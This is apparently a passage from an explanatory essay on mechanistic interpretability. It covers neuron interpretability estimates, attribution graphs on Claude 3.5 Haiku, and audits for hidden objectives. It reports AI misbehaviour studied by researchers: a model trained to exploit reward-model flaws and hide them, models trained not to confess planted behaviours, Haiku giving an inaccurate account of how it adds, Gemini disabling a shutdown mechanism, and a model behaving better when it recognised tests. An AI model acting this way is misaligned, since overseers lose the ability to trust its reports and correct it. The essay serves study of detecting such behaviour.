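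The 2020 work also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination, and that he never saw a second example. He attributes most of the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to design faults that made it hard for the deeper layers to learn. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

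He proposes that neurons in language models grow by *recursive generalisation*, adding meanings related to those they already detect. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay, describes another neuron that was active on words beginning with "pr", some base64 web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses turned out to contain encoded "pr" words.

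The essay's main estimate covers neuron *poles* (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activity was counted, though he says these samples were relatively small. He also looked at 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL.

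| Model | Interpreter | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-4 | A short explanation accounts for over half the variation | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Cammarata with newer AI tools | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audit | One main job | Roughly 90% of poles |

The GPT-2 sample is large enough, since 500 randomly chosen neurons give a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. But both the interpreter and the standard changed between 2023 and 2026, and Mowshowitz warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Some of the rise surely comes from better interpreters, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what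 one treats as a single thing.

That dependence is the main reason for doubt. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, because a neuron whose own meaning is harmless could combine with others to produce something dangerous.

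Other critics are more dismissive. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) says that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, because someone could name every neuron in a model and still know very little about what the neurons do together.

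The salmon test would help here too. Researchers could mix the activity of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same interpreters, without telling them which were mixtures, to find a single meaning. If they often succeeded, a rate of 90 per cent for real neurons would mean little. Researchers could also train several networks from different seeds. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so the combinations should differ between networks. If neurons instead group things by similarity, many of the same groups should recur.

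Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may be common elsewhere. The MIT study's evidence concerns directions at the output, where there are far more tokens than dimensions. A network could have neurons with clear meanings that write overlapping patterns into the residual stream, and researchers would still need a way to separate those patterns.

### A component, an instrument or a pattern

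On the most literal view, a feature is a real component of the network, as a valve is of a heart. The evidence for this is stronger if different seeds and methods find the same feature, a larger dictionary doesn't split it, later parts of the network respond to it specifically, and changing it by an ordinary amount has the predicted effect. Periodic features in modular addition come close to meeting this standard. Most entries in a large dictionary don't, because they split in larger dictionaries and don't recur across seeds. Cammarata's neurons have an advantage, since a neuron is part of the network before anyone interprets it. His argument that no later neuron responds to the car pattern is also relevant evidence, but it counts against the pattern being a feature in this sense.

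In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith questions this view's assumption that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description. Nobody has said precisely what a single meaning is. For example, people dispute whether "V shape" is one meaning or "cats and cars" is two. If no fact about the network settles this dispute, counting the neurons with one meaning partly measures the interpreter's vocabulary.

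A more cautious view treats features as useful instruments. Joshi and colleagues lean towards this view and refer to van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. They say identifiability concerns which structure researchers can reliably recover, not which entities exist. What researchers can recover depends on the available tests. For instance, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. On this view, a researcher can use the bridge feature to predict and steer Claude without taking a position on whether the feature exists in Claude.

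This cautious view makes the comparison with probes more damaging, because an instrument has to be useful. A realist could say that a feature is real even if a probe detects harmful prompts better, but an instrumentalist can't defend features that way. The view would gain support if features let people do something that simpler tools could not. Joshi and colleagues mention an experiment in which chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts taken from a chess program. That is an excellent example of usefulness, but the concepts did not come from a sparse autoencoder.

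The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a position between these two in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data, and if someone who recognises it can make predictions that others cannot. For example, a picture might have 900 dots that form black and white bars, with 1 per cent of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Listing only the positions of the nine flipped dots takes around 90 bits, at about 10 bits each, plus a short description of the bars. If 90 dots are flipped, listing their positions takes about 900 bits, so this method is no shorter than listing every dot.

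The same calculation works for a dictionary. Suppose a layer's activity consists of 4,096 numbers of 8 bits each, or 32,768 bits per token. If a dictionary has 65,536 features and 100 are active at a time, naming each active feature takes 16 bits and giving its strength takes 8, for a total of 2,400 bits per token. The dictionary itself takes about 2.1 billion bits, but the total savings exceed that after roughly 71,000 tokens. This calculation ignores the copy's errors, which a fair comparison would have to count. The probes trained on copied activity showed that real dictionaries leave errors that matter.

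Dennett held that two people can see different patterns in the same data, with one accepting more exceptions in return for a simpler description, without either having to be wrong. So "Einstein" and "scientist, Germany, famous person" could both be real, even though they come from rival dictionaries. His view also applies to the random networks, whose activity compresses well because text has patterns. Those patterns are real, but they come from the language rather than from anything the network learned.

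To establish that a feature is a real pattern in what a network has learned, researchers would need to show that it shortens the description of the trained network more than that of a random one, and that it predicts what happens on new inputs and under intervention. The bridge feature has done well on the second test. For most of the millions of other features, researchers have only a label and a score, both of which a random network can also produce.

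## Claude's internal steps: whether looking inside finds what behaviour does not

Even a well-labelled feature does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for linking features into steps and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They hoped it would eventually reveal reasoning, including dangerous reasoning, that nobody could detect from a model's answers. Other researchers have since compared internal methods with questioning the model as ways to find hidden behaviour.

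### How an attribution graph is built

The method needs a more readable copy of the model, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the replacement model. This copy keeps the original's attention heads but replaces its neurons with the features of a *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one place in a model, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to later layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

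The replacement model is too inaccurate to study on its own. In a test that used a smaller language model and left out the easiest tokens, the replacement's first choice for the next token matched the original's only half the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's. They also copy from the original's run the attention patterns, which determine how much each head attends to each position. The outputs then match exactly, but this is not evidence for the features, because the corrections would make the outputs match with any set of features.

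An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the corrected model processing one prompt. It links the tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs. The number on each link is the activity of the first item multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. It then contributes 3 to the "Texas" feature's input. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input is 4.5. Two thirds of this comes from "Dallas", and the one ninth from the error term is unexplained.

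A graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes the features with the least influence on the output. Typically, a tenth of the features remain and the graph explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by intervention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer could have been a memorised response to "Dallas" and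 "capital", but the swap is good evidence that the model used Texas as a middle step.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended this work.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement rather than a test result, and their published examples are successes. Even in those, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

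The method's largest gap is that it copies attention patterns without explaining them. In one example, the model correctly chose "(B)", 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year, because the model found the right option by attending to it. The method would probably miss most of what Wang and colleagues discovered in GPT-2, since their circuit consists entirely of attention heads.

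Error terms are another gap. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious code, the model refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. This matters for safety because people use strange inputs to get around a model's training. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has switched another off.

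The choice of transcoder can also change how many steps the model appears to take. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues find the shorter graph easier to read but accept that it may misrepresent the order of causes in the original model. When they compared the effects of interventions in the original model and the transcoder-based replacement, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged badly after many layers.

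### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 is 95, and two main paths in the attribution graph lead to it. One works with approximate sizes, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". The other works with last digits, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activity of particular features. Disrupting the last digit of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. When they reversed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 and kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments are good evidence for two partly separate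 paths, but the account is not precise enough to predict the answer every time.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation had the same two paths as before and no carrying step. The error terms could hide such a step, but the interventions show that the two paths affect the answer, and Haiku's reply mentioned neither. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from text written by people and learned to add by a separate process.

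The model's outputs alone would have been a poor guide to how it adds. A correct answer fits either method, and the model's explanation of itself is misleading. Its mistakes might have helped, but a model that adds well makes few of them. Forgetting to carry makes an answer 10 too small, whereas a bad estimate with the right last digit can make it 10 too small or 10 too large. Even so, an error of 10 in either direction would not by itself show that the model uses two paths.

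The graph also led to a discovery that would have been very hard to make from outputs alone. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in text with no visible sums, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who saw only the correct year would have no reason to suspect that the model used the same component as for 36 + 59. This is unification on a small scale, since one part of the model helps explain several behaviours.

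This may not be the only good description of how language models add. Other researchers have found models that add by representing numbers on circles, as small networks trained on modular addition do. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features roughly equivalent to high- and low-precision versions of that method, and do not claim to have found the simplest way to divide up the computation.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use internal findings to argue that language models do more than imitate. They compare the opposing view to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Nobody needs to look inside a language model to rule out a literal table, because with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number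 of atoms in the observable universe. Internal evidence is more useful for finding out how a model combines memory with general methods. To add 36 and 59, for example, Haiku combines memorised sums of single digits with an estimate.

### Working backwards from an ending

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to choose each word as it came and look for a rhyme only at the end.

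Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". Activating a "green" feature there produced a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the activated word 70 per cent of the time. It also changed the earlier words in the line so that the new ending made sense.

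Someone without access to the internals could have found part of this by changing the rhyme in the first line and checking whether the early words of the second line changed. If those words changed, the model must have been taking the rhyme into account from the start. But this test would not show that the model had two particular endings available at the line break, or let anyone remove one and see the other take its place. Planning may also be less common than the example suggests, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

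In another example, the model's outputs gave much of the same evidence as the graph. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the graph showed it working backwards from the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working consistently ended at those answers. Anyone could have discovered this by changing the question. The graph gave the researchers a reason to test other answers and identified the intermediate steps, but it did not show why the model relied on the hint.

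### A model with a hidden objective

These researchers chose the behaviour before they looked for its mechanism, but an auditor has to find a problem without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a version of Claude to have a hidden objective and tested whether people could find it without being told what it was.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, for example. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests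 that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The result shows that more access helped, but it does not show that internal methods were necessary, because the successful teams could also read training documents that described the flaws in plain English.

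Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. A feature for the reward-model flaws was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the subject. Without the labels that mark who is speaking, it was active in only one of them. After a question about law schools, 42 per cent of the model's replies advised calling the emergency services and 56 per cent encouraged voting, both of which reward models supposedly rated highly. Suppressing the related features reduced these figures to 6 per cent and zero.

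This feature's constant activity adds to what the outputs showed, since most of the conversations had nothing to do with the flaws. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective and could search for features related to it. They caution that their method would quite probably miss an important problem in a model they knew less well.

### Audits with and without internal tools

A fair comparison needs many models and the same auditor using different tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the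 rest.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of target and tool 16 times. These are some of the results.

| Additional tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Many document openings for the target to continue | Behavioural | 58.0% |
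| Many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words the target has to continue | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

Internal tools did not beat the best behavioural ones. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent, while the best behavioural tool reached 86.6 per cent. Internal tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

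The success of the best behavioural tool also depended on how the models were trained. Judging by its figures, it succeeded only about 31 per cent of the time on the models that had learned from conversations. It probably did well on the others because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar documents when asked to continue a text. Developers could not rely on this tendency if a model acquired a bad objective in some other way.

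The three behavioural tools that did best also had a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts for them. When the auditor had to use the same techniques without this help, they were no better than chat alone. Three of the internal tools, including the sparse autoencoder, examined activity from just 50 general questions. The variety of prompts may therefore explain some of the difference between internal and behavioural tools, but the published comparison does not include internal tools with the same help.

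Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. It sometimes ignored the tool, could not tell the useful evidence from noise, or did not form a guess from it. A better auditor might get more from internal tools, but also from conversations.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another set of audits, in which a language model tried to identify a bias that researchers had planted in other models. Audits without internal tools succeeded more often when the target tended to state its bias (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools would be most valuable on models that never mention their bias, so a benchmark made up mostly of models that do will underestimate what such tools could add. The researchers also recommend testing internal tools alongside ordinary questioning, since anyone who can read a model's internal activity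 can almost certainly question it too.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that we should expect results like these. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can follow an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. They think AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

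The argument is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but less so against an explanation of one behaviour, such as Haiku's method for adding two-digit numbers, which can be described in a paragraph. But a model has an enormous number of behaviours, and if each short prompt takes a few hours to analyse, researchers will not cover many of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that simplification removes exceptions, which are often where the danger lies. In an older online debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimated that losing 2 per cent of GPT-4's performance in predicting text, measured against a very crude predictor, would make it no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that accounted for 90 per cent of the performance could therefore omit everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and more dangerous, than earlier models. Another participant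 replied that the important differences might be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could study without explaining everything else, though they would first have to find them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, but in one test they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random values. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model handled one task, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". This is closer to the truth if only tools that beat simpler ones count as returns, but too harsh if knowledge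 counts too, since researchers learned things they had not expected from the rhyme and addition experiments.

Their proposed alternative, representation engineering, also involves looking inside the model. Researchers find a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it without tracing a circuit. They therefore object to explaining models one small part at a time, not to using internal evidence. Their alternative has also had setbacks. In the 2026 comparison, steering towards honesty, a technique of this general kind, reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3 per cent.

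Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more moderate position. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, it announced in December 2025 that it would pursue "pragmatic interpretability" instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that represents it, and try the simplest methods first, such as reading what the model writes and changing the prompt.

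Earlier that year, two members of the team had used simple methods to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown mechanism so that it could finish its work, which looked like self-preservation. The model stopped resisting when they changed the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Confusion about the instructions was therefore a better explanation than self-preservation, and they did not need to trace a circuit to find it.

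Measurable tasks make it harder for researchers to mistake an attractive explanation for a useful one. But a method for looking inside a model could do badly on today's tasks and still become useful later. A task can also be a poor substitute for the real problem, because finding a behaviour that researchers planted may not be much like finding one that nobody intended.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

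Defenders of internal methods reply that tests still cover too few inputs. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains a certain eight-letter password, a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it, because there are about 209 billion possible passwords. Barez and colleagues say that standard behavioural safety measures also do not reliably catch models that behave well in training while concealing a different aim.

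Today's internal methods have much the same weakness. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and leaves out inactive features. If the model had a feature for the password, it would normally be inactive on messages without the password, so it would not appear in their graphs. A complete account of the model would include that feature, but nobody has one for any large model.

How much a clean result should reassure us depends on how often the method detects problems that exist. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous objective, and a method would detect such an objective 25 per cent of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent. If the method would detect it 99 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a clean result from their own method would be only modest evidence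 that a model is safe.

Interventions also show effects only in the situations where researchers try them. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of internal patterns that it calls the J-space. Once a pattern for "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Someone who had tested only ordinary conversation would have concluded that the J-space did little. The finding does not show that reading the J-space would uncover hidden behaviour better than questioning Claude would.

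Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a model can recognise that it is being tested. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, according to its September 2025 system card. The suppression could have disrupted other things too, so the result does not show exactly how the model would act outside a test. But it gave the researchers a reason to doubt the model's good behaviour that they could not have found in its answers to the original tests.
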